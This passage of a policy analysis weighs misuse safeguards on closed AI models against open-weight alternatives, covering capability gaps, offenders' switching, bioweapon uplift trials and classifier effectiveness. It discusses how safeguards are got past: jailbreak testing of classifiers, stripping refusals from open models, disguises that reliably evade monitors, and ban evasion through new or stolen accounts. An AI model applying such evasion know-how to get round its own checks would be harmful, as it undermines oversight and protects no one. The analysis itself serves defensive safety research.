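Other measurements of cyber ability show similar gaps. CAISI found GLM-5.2 about equal to Opus 4.6, a gap of four months. Lyptus Research tested models on 291 tasks and put open-weight models about 5.7 months behind, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months safety researchers find*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model in October 2026, scored 160 on the cyber version of Epoch's index, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mantell and Stewart warn that some of these scores come from only a few tests.

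Epoch's figure of six to seven months is measured to October, not to the release of GLM-5.3. Z.ai announced the model on 14 August and planned to publish the weights about two weeks later. If it kept to that plan, the lead at release was around five months. Anthropic reached about the same figure by comparing when models could first do a particular job. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview was the first model that could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish on its own, and that GLM-5.3 could do this five months later.

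On Epoch's index, GLM-5.3 was still five points below Mythos Preview. Both findings can be right, because an open-weight model may be able to do the same dangerous task as the closed one, but less reliably. For estimating harm, whether a model can do the task matters more than whether it matches the closed model's score. Anthropic has a commercial interest in drawing attention to a rival's risks, but CAISI also assessed GLM-5.3 in September and found it the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity.

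### No figure for biology

No one appears to have published an estimate of how far open-weight models trail in abilities that would help someone make a biological weapon. AISI says its results for cybersecurity can't be extended to other abilities. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biology questions, but checked only whether the model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were correct.

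GLM-5.2's score on GPQA Diamond, which covers biology, chemistry and physics, is a little evidence that open-weight models have nearly caught up in knowledge that an exam can test. It doesn't show whether a model could guide an amateur through laboratory work. The lead in biology could be longer than the general one if developers filter virology out of their training data, or shorter if a closed model's strengths lie in long programming tasks that have little to do with biology. The size of the biology lead matters a great deal to the argument because Greenblatt's estimate of 100,000 expected deaths a year concerned biological weapons. The estimated lead of four to seven months comes from cybersecurity and may not apply to that threat.

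### Why the true lead may be longer or shorter

Public comparisons leave out unreleased models. Epoch says its estimate of the gap may therefore be too low, because the leading closed companies don't always release their most capable models. Raschka adds that these companies may have reached a given score privately before a public model did.

The gap between open-weight models and released closed models is the better measure for judging safeguards on a public product, while the gap that counts unreleased models is better for judging how much time society could have to prepare. Suppose a company keeps a model private for three months and then releases it with safeguards, and an open-weight equivalent arrives four months after that. The company was ahead for seven months, but its safeguards were in use for only four months before misusers had a comparable alternative. The extra three months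 help only if the company uses them to prepare defences, for example by giving defenders early access, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

The lead may be shorter than it looks because testers seldom tune their methods to an open-weight model. When CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommended for mathematics, GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% higher. Allowing a model more tokens can matter much more. In the Lyptus study, raising GPT-5.3 Codex's limit from two million tokens to ten million increased the length of the tasks it could handle from 3.1 to 10.5 hours of human work. An attacker can use more tokens than a tester did, and people can keep improving an open-weight model after its release.

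However, these comparisons use the largest open-weight models, which many people can't run. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards caught up with what had been the best AI within a year. So someone who can't rent large machines, or doesn't want a hosting company to see what they are doing, may have to wait several months longer for the same capabilities.

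For cybersecurity, five months is a reasonable estimate of the time between a closed model's release and the release of a comparable open one, and anything from two to nine months is plausible. If society needs 24 months to complete its defences and 90% of people switch to the open model, as in the previous section's example, safeguards would keep 29% of their value with a five-month lead, 18% with two months and 44% with nine. They would keep more if fewer people switched or society completed its defences sooner.

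### Chips

The gap has mostly not widened so far, even though developers of open-weight models, most of them Chinese, have less computing power than the leading American companies. Epoch estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations and that training GPT-5 took about eleven times as many, though it calls the GPT-5 figure speculative. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148.2 to GPT-5's 150.0. According to 4o4-ai's *My bets on open models mid 2026*, Lambert was surprised that closed models hadn't pulled further ahead, given their advantage in computing power. He also thought that closed models tend to be more robust and more useful than open-weight models with similar scores.

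A shortage of chips also limits some kinds of progress more than others. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training, the training done after a model has learned from a large collection of text. Z.ai made these gains, including those in cybersecurity, in about two months. Post-training also needs chips, but a developer without enough to train a new base model may still be able to add dangerous abilities to the one it has.

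Chips could matter more if the best training methods come to need more of them, or need something else only large companies have. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, Lambert suggests that closed companies might pull ahead by training their models directly on feedback from users. A developer with few customers would find this hard to copy. He thinks the long-term gap depends more on economics than on ability, because developers need revenue to pay for larger models. Tighter controls on chip sales, which Anthropic asked for in July 2026, would therefore probably lengthen the lead over years but have little effect on the next few releases.

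### Distillation and measures against it

No one knows how many months a developer saves by training its model on a closed model's answers. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reports that researchers suspected Z.ai of distilling GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Such suspicions are hard to confirm from outside because models trained on similar text can also give similar answers.

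A White House memorandum of 23 April 2026 argued that models made by unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original" and appear comparable only on select tests. If so, some of the progress on public tests isn't real, which would fit the larger gaps on private ones. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this had been true a few months earlier but no longer always was, citing the cyber ability of Z.ai's GLM-5.1. AISI's tests of the later GLM-5.2 partly support him, since it matched Opus 4.6 on the narrow tasks but fell behind in the long attack.

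Closed companies can make distillation harder with much the same identity checks, account monitoring and bans that their misuse teams use. If these safeguards slow distillation, they also lengthen the lead. This complicates the argument for moving effort to alignment research, which assumes that the value of safeguards depends on the lead but that safeguards don't affect it. Suppose measures against distillation extend the lead from four months to six. In the example with 24 months and 90% switching, the other misuse safeguards would then keep 32.5% of their value instead of 25%.

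A single company can't achieve this effect alone, because a developer that can't copy its model can copy another leading one. The measures work only if every company with a model near the top adopts them. Closed companies also have a commercial reason to stop competitors from copying their products, and would probably keep paying for this work even if they cut spending on misuse safeguards. So the effect is a reason to protect the shared tools for monitoring accounts, but not to hire more people to write classifiers for particular weapons.

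Withholding a model prevents large-scale distillation more thoroughly, because outsiders can't query it. Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Mythos Preview, yet Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had a comparable ability five months later. Z.ai may have learned from other closed models, but the case suggests that withholding one model doesn't delay an open-weight equivalent for long.

In July 2026, Amodei proposed measures against distillation and mandatory safety tests. Measures against distillation slow a developer's progress in everything, including harmless abilities. A safety test could lengthen the lead in one dangerous ability without affecting the rest, but it would need the cooperation of China, where most of the leading open-weight developers are.

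### Developers' decisions to publish

The lead also depends on whether developers keep publishing the weights of their best models, and some don't. Epoch's data list Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through an interface, although Alibaba publishes the weights of other Qwen models. Meta, which publishes the weights of Llama, didn't publish those of Muse Spark when it released the model in April 2026. Muse Spark scored 155.1 on Epoch's index, almost the same as Claude Opus 4.6 had scored two months earlier. The best open-weight model that month, Kimi K2.6, scored 151.6. If Meta had published Muse Spark's weights, the lead would have been about two months instead of five.

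According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai planned to delay releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI who believed that no Chinese developer had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Concordia is not an outside observer, since it had worked with Z.ai on its safety framework.

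Z.ai's two-week delay adds little to a lead of about five months, and the company gave no sign that it wanted to withhold such models permanently. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai presented the release as a challenge to Anthropic's restricted access to Mythos, and argued that small security teams and open-source developers should also have strong tools for cyber defence. The delay matters more as a precedent, because a company that has postponed one release for safety reasons could delay a more dangerous model for longer.

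### Government measures

China's government could affect the lead more than any American measure, because it has authority over the developers that publish the strongest weights. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) reported that China proposed draft export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October. The controls would cover deploying restricted models abroad, and the commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. But the draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases, and would give open-source exports simpler licensing. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro less than three weeks after the draft appeared. As drafted, the controls look unlikely to stop routine releases, though they could let officials block a particular model that alarms them.

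The United States has so far not restricted the publication of open-weight models. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. The White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models for cyber risk reportedly don't cover open-weight models (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*). In November the Republican chairs of two House committees recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open-weight models (The Record, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*).

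Such a bar would affect companies that follow the law, but attackers could still download the weights. It might slowly lengthen closed models' lead if it reduced Chinese developers' income, while support for American open-weight models would tend to shorten it. The American models also limit how much any restriction in China could achieve. Without recent Chinese releases, the best open-weight model in Raschka's comparison would have been Amazon's Ergo, and the gap on 3 December would have been about six months instead of three.

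## Whether people blocked by closed models turn to open ones

The argument for moving effort to alignment research assumes that most of the harm that safeguards on closed models block will happen anyway through open-weight models. Chan, in *AI risks from non-state actors*, uses the term "safety arbitrage" for malicious groups seeking out whichever AI system restricts them least. He expects this to happen but doesn't estimate how often. The evidence from cases in 2025 and 2026 is mixed. People who make child abuse images already favour open models, while many hackers and scammers have made some effort to keep using closed ones.

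### What makes switching easy

Safeguards on open-weight models have had little effect in government tests, even before anyone altered the models. In AISI's cyber tests, the safeguards on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro hardly interfered. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task but complied after a few more attempts.

CAISI found GLM-5.2 somewhat stricter than that suggests. The model refused most of 30 requests for help with cyberattacks that clearly stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. But it never refused on ten tasks that involved turning a known software flaw into a working attack, with no openly malicious purpose. Its refusals seem to depend more on what users say about their purpose than on the work they ask for. It answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models,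 though less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested.

CAISI treats these results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because users can remove the refusals. In November 2025, Casper said that a simple search of Hugging Face returned about 7,000 models deliberately trained to have no safeguards. The count doesn't show how capable these models are or how many people use them to cause harm.

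Open-weight models are also cheaper, as AISI's comparison shows:

| Work | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| One long cyber run (100 million tokens) | $85 (Claude Opus 4.6) | $46 (GLM-5.2) |
| One long cyber run (100 million tokens) | $85 (Claude Opus 4.5) | $1.19 (DeepSeek V4-Pro) |
| One task that both models always solved | $15.17 (Claude Opus 4.6) | $6.12 (GLM-5.2) |
| One task that both models always solved | $12.50 (Claude Opus 4.5) | $0.28 (DeepSeek V4-Pro) |

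AISI calculated these costs from the prices developers advertise for their own services. An attacker who pays those prices sends every request through the developer's computers, so the low price doesn't include privacy. For its $1.19, DeepSeek V4-Pro also made less progress in the simulated attack than Opus 4.5.

Price probably matters little to serious criminals. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking criminal who wanted $1.5 million to $2.5 million for the data from a single break-in. Someone expecting that much won't choose a model to save $39 on a run. The savings matter more to people who make thousands of small attempts, such as scammers.

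### What makes switching hard

Hardware is one obstacle. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on rented H200, B200 and B300 chips, which Nvidia makes for data centres. People who don't rent such chips can use a hosting company or the developer's website, but either can read their requests and close their accounts. They can also run a smaller, less capable model at home.

Criminals also seem to struggle to develop custom models and rely instead on established ones such as Gemini, according to the February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). For example, the sellers of a toolkit called Xanthorox advertised it on underground forums as a private, self-hosted AI for writing malware, but Google found that it ran on several commercial products, including Gemini. Google shut down the accounts and projects behind it. The advertising suggests that criminals want a model nobody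 can monitor, but the sellers apparently found it easier to resell closed ones.

Another obstacle is that open-weight models perform worse on long tasks, such as AISI's simulated attack. That would matter little to a scammer who wants messages translated, but a lot to a hacker who wants the model to run a whole operation. In most of the cyber operations that Anthropic described in September 2026, the attackers had Claude carry out or coordinate much of the work.

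Habit may keep some offenders on closed models too. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) reports that of 832 accounts Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity, 80% had misused Claude Code, a finished product that can write and run programs. Someone who leaves it has to find or build a substitute. Other offenders use closed models for ordinary office work. According to the October edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), a scam centre, probably in Myanmar, used ChatGPT to organise schedules, assign dormitory places and manage its accounts.

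Some offenders don't seem to worry much about monitoring. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) mentions users in Cambodia who identified themselves as scam workers, for example by giving their occupation as "scammer" when they asked ChatGPT for tax advice. People this careless have little reason to look for a more private model until someone bans them.

### Which models offenders used

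Several state-linked groups have used closed American models when they could have used open ones. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude. The security blog mbgsec (2025) remarked that there were plenty of Chinese models to choose from. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a Russian espionage operation that used AI at every stage, from finding targets to sorting stolen data. OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026) describes accounts, probably from China, that used VPNs to reach ChatGPT and had it produce comments and cartoons criticising American policy.

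Criminals have stolen access to closed models instead of settling for open ones. They look for API keys, which let a customer's software use a model, and run their own work at the customer's expense. One attacker linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used a stolen key for about three weeks. A politically motivated hacker who targeted European parties ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. The Russian-speaking criminal who had wanted up to $2.5 million for stolen data later attacked about thirty AI companies in four days in a failed attempt to reach an unreleased version of Claude.

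Open-weight models lose their price advantage when an attacker steals access to a closed model, because the victim pays the bill. The attacker's requests are also mixed in with the victim's legitimate ones, which offers some of the privacy of a self-hosted model. Demand for Claude is strong enough that another group sold fake access to it. Customers thought they were getting Claude at a discount, but the group sent their requests to a different model and stole their account details.

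Attackers have built closed models into malware. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that adversaries had begun using AI-enabled malware in live operations, and the two 2026 editions each describe a program that sends requests to Gemini while it runs. This is risky for the attacker because Google can disable the accounts the program depends on.

Safeguards may also push misusers towards weaker closed models. Apart from one case of distillation, none of the misuse in Anthropic's September report involved its most capable models, Claude Fable and Mythos. The offenders used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus instead. Anthropic says that strong safeguards greatly reduce the ability of Fable and Mythos to do harmful cyber work. Limited access to some Mythos models, or misuse that Anthropic failed to detect, could also explain the pattern. But if the safeguards caused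 it, some blocked users turned first to another Claude model, where Anthropic could still monitor them.

Child abuse images are the clearest case of offenders preferring open models. According to Casper, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove such images from the internet, found that open-source models remain offenders' "tool of choice". Offenders can run these models offline on their own devices, where others are unlikely to detect or block what they make. Many may never have tried a closed model, but the harm they cause still counts towards the share that moves to open models, because closed models' safeguards don't prevent it.

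Most of the obstacles that hackers face are absent here. Offenders can run the models on hardware they already own, and they probably care more about avoiding detection than about having the best model. The same could become true of other crimes as small open-weight models improve.

### What people did after a refusal or a ban

OpenAI's February 2026 report describes the closest thing to an observed switch from a closed model to an open one. In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a status report on a campaign that was clearly the same one and had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The user's other reports mentioned AI models that teams ran locally, and one claimed that teams in the user's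 province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5.

OpenAI couldn't confirm that claim and doesn't know whether an open-weight model helped with the plan. The user's request already contained a detailed outline, and the status report broadly followed it, so people could have done the rest themselves. The refusal seems to have prevented very little, but there was little harm to prevent, since the campaign's videos had only a handful of views and most of its posts got no response. The user also kept returning to ChatGPT for editing, even though local models were apparently available.

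Other offenders moved between closed models or returned to the one that had banned them. OpenAI linked an influence operation that Anthropic exposed in 2025 to an actor OpenAI had disrupted the year before. Another operation, Stop News, came back to ChatGPT after OpenAI disrupted it in 2024. It also made videos with other companies' tools, which OpenAI couldn't identify. Large scam centres often restart after a ban and change some of their behaviour to avoid detection. OpenAI also banned a Chinese-language phishing group that had used ChatGPT to research what it could automate with DeepSeek, but couldn't confirm that the group went ahead.

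Some groups prepare for bans. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes China-linked hackers who tried to automate opening premium accounts, so that losing one would matter little. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* reports that one reseller network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts and replaced those that Anthropic banned. The network's customers wanted to copy Claude, so they aren't typical misusers, but attackers also buy access from resellers, according to Anthropic's September report.

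If a banned offender opens a new account instead of switching to an open-weight model, the ban still hasn't prevented the harm. This makes safeguards less valuable than they look, whether or not open-weight models exist. Past cases also probably understate how many people would switch if bans worked better, because someone who can easily open another account has no reason to rent servers to run an open-weight model.

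Suppose a company bans 100 people. Sixty return with new accounts, 20 switch to an open-weight model and 20 give up. If the company then finds a way to keep out the 60 who returned, and half of them switch and half give up, the share of banned people who switch rises from 20% to 50%. The improvement still stops 30 more people, but that is only half of the people it keeps out.

According to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025), the adversaries OpenAI identified typically planned with ChatGPT and then used other models to carry out their schemes. Attackers can use open and closed models together, so open models may make closed ones more valuable to them.

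### What the companies can't see

Closed companies reported most of these cases, and they can monitor only their own services. Anthropic acknowledged this in its report on the Chinese espionage campaign, in a passage that mbgsec reproduced. The June edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) likewise describes OpenAI as only one part of the AI world. Nobody has comparable information about people who run models on their own machines.

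The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* that more sophisticated attackers may choose open-source models to avoid monitoring. If so, the most capable offenders are the most likely to be missing from the companies' reports. The companies also select which cases to publish. Guru and colleagues picked their 832 accounts because there was enough detail to analyse them, and Anthropic says its September report covers its most notable and novel cases, not typical misuse.

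This bias could be large. Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse AI and 900 of them run open-weight models at home. If companies with closed models catch half of the other 100, their reports will describe 50 offenders, all using closed models. The reports would look the same if nobody had switched to open models and the companies had caught 5% of all 1,000 people.

Evidence from victims and intercepted attacks could help, but it often doesn't identify the model. In May 2026, Google reported that criminals had planned a mass attack using a previously unknown software flaw. It was highly confident that they had used AI to find and exploit the flaw, partly because their code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. Google didn't think they had used Gemini, but it didn't identify the model.

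The companies' reports show that some capable groups prefer closed models when they can get them. They are weaker evidence of what those groups would do if they couldn't. Most of the groups were getting useful help until the company banned them, so they had little reason to switch. The criminals who stole keys are better evidence, because they accepted extra work and risk to keep using closed models. But even they still had ways to get access.

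The record also covers a period when open-weight models were weaker. Anthropic's most recent cases end in August 2026, the month Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Hackers who preferred Claude to the open-weight models of early 2026 might not prefer it to GLM-5.3.

### How much of the harm is likely to move

Nobody has measured the share of harm that moves to open-weight models, so any figure is a judgement. The ranges below assume that an open-weight model can do the task and that the closed company's bans mostly hold. The last column uses the formula from the earlier section, with a lead of five months and 24 months until society's defences are complete.

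| Group | Share of blocked harm that moves | Value that safeguards keep |
|---|---|---|
| Low-skill offenders | 20–50% | 60–84% |
| Organised criminals | 50–80% | 37–60% |
| States | 80–95% | 25–37% |

States have the money and staff to run any published model, and China's security services may already be doing so. Their continued use of Claude and ChatGPT shows that they like these products, but it probably doesn't show that they depend on them. If closed models blocked them, some of the harm would still not shift to open-weight models, because those models do worse on long operations and some units would find switching too much trouble.

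Organised criminals can afford to rent machines, and running a published model is much easier than developing one. But Xanthorox and the trade in stolen keys suggest that many of them lack the skill or patience to run one themselves. The upper end of the range for this group is more likely if companies make stolen keys and replacement accounts hard to use, since both are currently easier than running a model.

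The range for low-skill offenders applies to work that needs a large model, such as hacking or help with a biological weapon. For child abuse images, the share is probably above 80%, because suitable models already run on ordinary devices. An amateur who wants a large model can use a Chinese developer's website, but may give up if the site refuses the request or closes the account.

Greenblatt's estimate of expected deaths from biological weapons mainly concerned amateurs, so the argument for moving effort away from safeguards may be weakest for the threat that worries him most. If closed models led open ones by five months and defences took 36 months to complete, safeguards would keep 57 to 83% of their value against amateurs. But the lead in biology is unknown. And if a skilled person hosted a large open-weight model without safeguards and sold access to it, as Xanthorox's sellers claimed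 to do, amateurs would need neither hardware nor skill, and the share of them who turn to open models could rise towards that of organised criminals.

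## What misuse safeguards on closed models prevent and what they cost

Safeguards on closed models may keep some of their value once open-weight models exist, but this matters only if that value was large to begin with. Safeguards prevent harm only if a closed model would really help someone cause it and the safeguards block that help often enough. Most of the controlled research on whether models give such help concerns biological weapons.

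### Whether models help people make biological weapons

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the most realistic test, a laboratory trial that the research organisation Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience. Each was given 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work alone on five tasks, such as growing cells and assembling DNA, that together resemble the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. About half, chosen at random, had only the internet. The others could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

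So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling all five tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also got further through the procedures, leading at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

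Holden Karnofsky, who led the drafting of Anthropic's current safety policy, wrote in February 2026 that the company had switched on stronger protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. He said it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He mentioned a well-resourced randomised trial whose results were still to come. He didn't name it, but he may have meant Active Site's trial, which came out that month with some funding from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

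Some of the failures in Active Site's trial came from bad advice rather than poor laboratory technique. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. In the DNA assembly task, 60 people in the group with models asked for materials, but only 29 had a combination of DNA pieces and a method that could have worked. Of those 29, 12 (41%) succeeded. At the same rate, about 25 of all 60 would have succeeded, twice as many, though the people who made the right choices may also have been better at laboratory work. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, so a repeat of the trial could find more uplift.

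In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer. The problems came from eight sets of tests, and novices had up to 13 hours for the longest. Those who could use models were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. But the models alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices weren't getting everything the models could offer. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) takes this result and Active Site's as a sign that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work.

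Two later trials asked people to write plans for an attack. In the larger one, by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, 527 non-experts planned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, some with an unreleased model and some with only the internet. Specialists then graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports no material uplift for biological weapons, but some for radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material. An improvement counted as material only if it was statistically clear and covered at least 10% of the scale, both for people who wrote a new plan and for people who revised an old one. The trial therefore does not rule out a smaller but real improvement in biology.

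Reflection AI, an American developer of open-weight models, ran the most recent and smallest trial before releasing its first model, Beam. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes giving 20 people without a science education five hours to plan a laboratory reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, ten using Beam and ten using Kimi K3. Seventeen scored zero, and one person with Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85% of that group's combined total. Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift, but the trial can't establish that because it had no group without a model. Average scores are also a poor guide to this risk, since one successful attacker is enough to cause a pandemic.

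Both Beam and Kimi K3 had scored about twice as high as human experts on a test of practical knowledge about dangerous pathogens. Their users still scored zero, which is another sign that novices may manage to use little of a model's knowledge. Beam's training to refuse such requests may also have limited its users, but an attacker could remove that training.

Trained people seem to gain more. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial in which biologists with PhDs drafted protocols for a catastrophic biological scenario. Those with a model scored 0.64 on average, against 0.37 for those with only the internet, although the graders judged none of the protocols fully workable. By June 2026 Anthropic thought Claude Mythos 5, without its safeguards, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". No one appears to have tested whether trained people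 also do better laboratory work with a model.

This makes the previous section's estimates less reassuring about safeguards. Safeguards remain most useful against amateurs, who find it hardest to run a large open-weight model. But the clearest evidence of uplift on weapons work comes from trained people, who could more easily run such a model or find someone to run it.

How much uplift would increase deaths is also uncertain. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that an outbreak caused by people would be twice as likely if a future version of Active Site's trial found that models made novices five times as successful. So they evidently thought that other obstacles would still stop many attackers. Laboratory inexperience may not be a strong obstacle. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia,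 Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), by scientists at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, argues that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills.

There is probably some harm for safeguards to prevent, then, but reasonable estimates of its size could differ by a factor of ten or more. Luca Righetti, a senior author of Active Site's trial, argued in a post for METR (2026) that companies should build safeguards before trials show they are urgently needed, because the work takes months. A developer that can still tighten safeguards after release can tolerate a few months of somewhat higher risk while it waits for results. His argument doesn't apply to published weights, because their developer can't tighten safeguards after release.

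### How well the safeguards work

Anthropic releases its most capable model in two versions, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), they are the same model, but Fable has additional safeguards that block certain work in biology and cybersecurity. Anyone can buy access to Fable. When Anthropic introduced this arrangement with version 5, it offered Mythos only to selected partners, as *Behold Mythos!* describes. Classifiers check requests to Fable for several subjects, including biology and chemistry, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers any request they flag. A biologist whose request is wrongly flagged therefore gets a weaker answer, but not necessarily a refusal.

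*Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper Anthropic published in January 2026, reports that testers invited by the company spent more than 1,700 hours attacking its classifiers. None of them found a single method that got answers to all eight of the test's dangerous questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. This is strong evidence that the classifiers protect against a reusable trick that works on any question, but weaker evidence that they protect against a patient attacker who needs only part of the information and gets each piece in a different way.

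Gupta and colleagues report a rare comparison of the same model before and after Amazon added protections. After finding uplift for radiological weapons, Amazon trained the model on examples of the problem and updated the system that screens its conversations. When Amazon repeated the test, the uplift no longer exceeded the threshold.

Classifiers also work only when they are switched on. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons were off for eleven months of exchanges with its contractors. This doesn't mean that any contractor misused the model. But 1,700 hours of attacks on a classifier test only how it handles the traffic that passes through it.

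In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026). This suggests its monitoring can find trained users as well as careless ones. It is unclear how much harm the blocking prevented, since the scientists may have had other ways to continue. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Misuse of Its AI* (2026) adds that the company's latest models have stronger safeguards against research that people could also use to make weapons.

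### Catching a user who needs many answers

Individual classifiers don't need to be very reliable if an attacker needs many answers and one detection is enough to stop them. In Greenblatt's earlier example, which comes from Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, a 5% chance of detection on each of 100 queries gives a 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4% chance of catching the attacker. The result changes quickly with the number of queries and the quality of the monitor:

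| Chance of catching each query | Queries needed | Chance of catching the user |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 99.4% |
| 5% | 30 | 79% |
| 5% | 10 | 40% |
| 1% | 100 | 63% |

Greenblatt assumed that an attacker needs the equivalent of many hours of expert advice. He acknowledged that a model might instead help by occasionally giving a very good answer, in which case 1 to 30 queries could be dangerous. He thought this less likely, but said the disagreement might depend on this question. The second scenario probably becomes more likely as models become more capable, because they can do more work in response to a single request.

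The formula also assumes that the queries are independent. Suppose instead that one attacker in five has a disguise that always gets past the monitor, while the others face a 6.25% chance of being caught per query. The monitor still catches 5% of dangerous queries on average, but it now catches only about 80% of attackers. A test that reports an average catch rate can't distinguish this case from the one with independent queries. Greenblatt wanted the monitor to combine several different models partly because one disguise is less likely to get past all of them.

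Detection must also stop the attacker from trying again. In Greenblatt's plan, customers prove their identity before they can ask a specialised model about biology, and the developer bans anyone it catches and reports them to the FBI. Without reliable identity checks, an attacker can return with a new account. At a 5% catch rate, someone who did this after every ban would be banned about five times while getting 100 answers. That would be a minor obstacle for the resellers described in the previous section, who replaced thousands of banned accounts. Better identity checks could therefore improve protection more than a better classifier.

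Even a 99.4% catch rate may not be enough if there are many attackers. With 200 attackers, the chance that at least one gets through is about 70%. Greenblatt proposed that the developer respond to the number of attempts. For example, if the FBI had more than three open investigations into people building weapons with the developer's models, the developer would either shut down the biology service or make its monitoring much more reliable.

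He thought cybercrime was different because the harm depends more on volume. Many people already hack for a living, so a model that isn't far better than they are does damage mainly by making their labour cheaper. A developer trying to keep damage below $100 million might be able to tolerate up to 100,000 criminal queries, whereas a few hundred could be too many for a biological weapon. But cybercrime is harder to police in other ways. A developer can keep biology out of its main model and sell it separately, but it can't do the same with hacking skills, so it has to monitor every customer. Strict identity checks may be impractical at that scale.

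The argument about volume is weaker now than when Greenblatt made it. Closed models can now build sophisticated attacks from start to finish, and one successful attack on an important target can do great damage. For such attacks, cybersecurity has become more like biology, in that a developer can't rely on noticing a large number of small offences.

### What the safeguards cost

When Anthropic first published its classifiers, in January 2025, they added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. The January 2026 version screens every exchange with a classifier that needs little computation and sends only suspicious exchanges to one that needs more. Anthropic reported that this took a fortieth of the computation of running the more demanding classifier on every exchange. The added computation is therefore no longer a strong reason to cut back on safeguards, at least at a company that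 uses this design.

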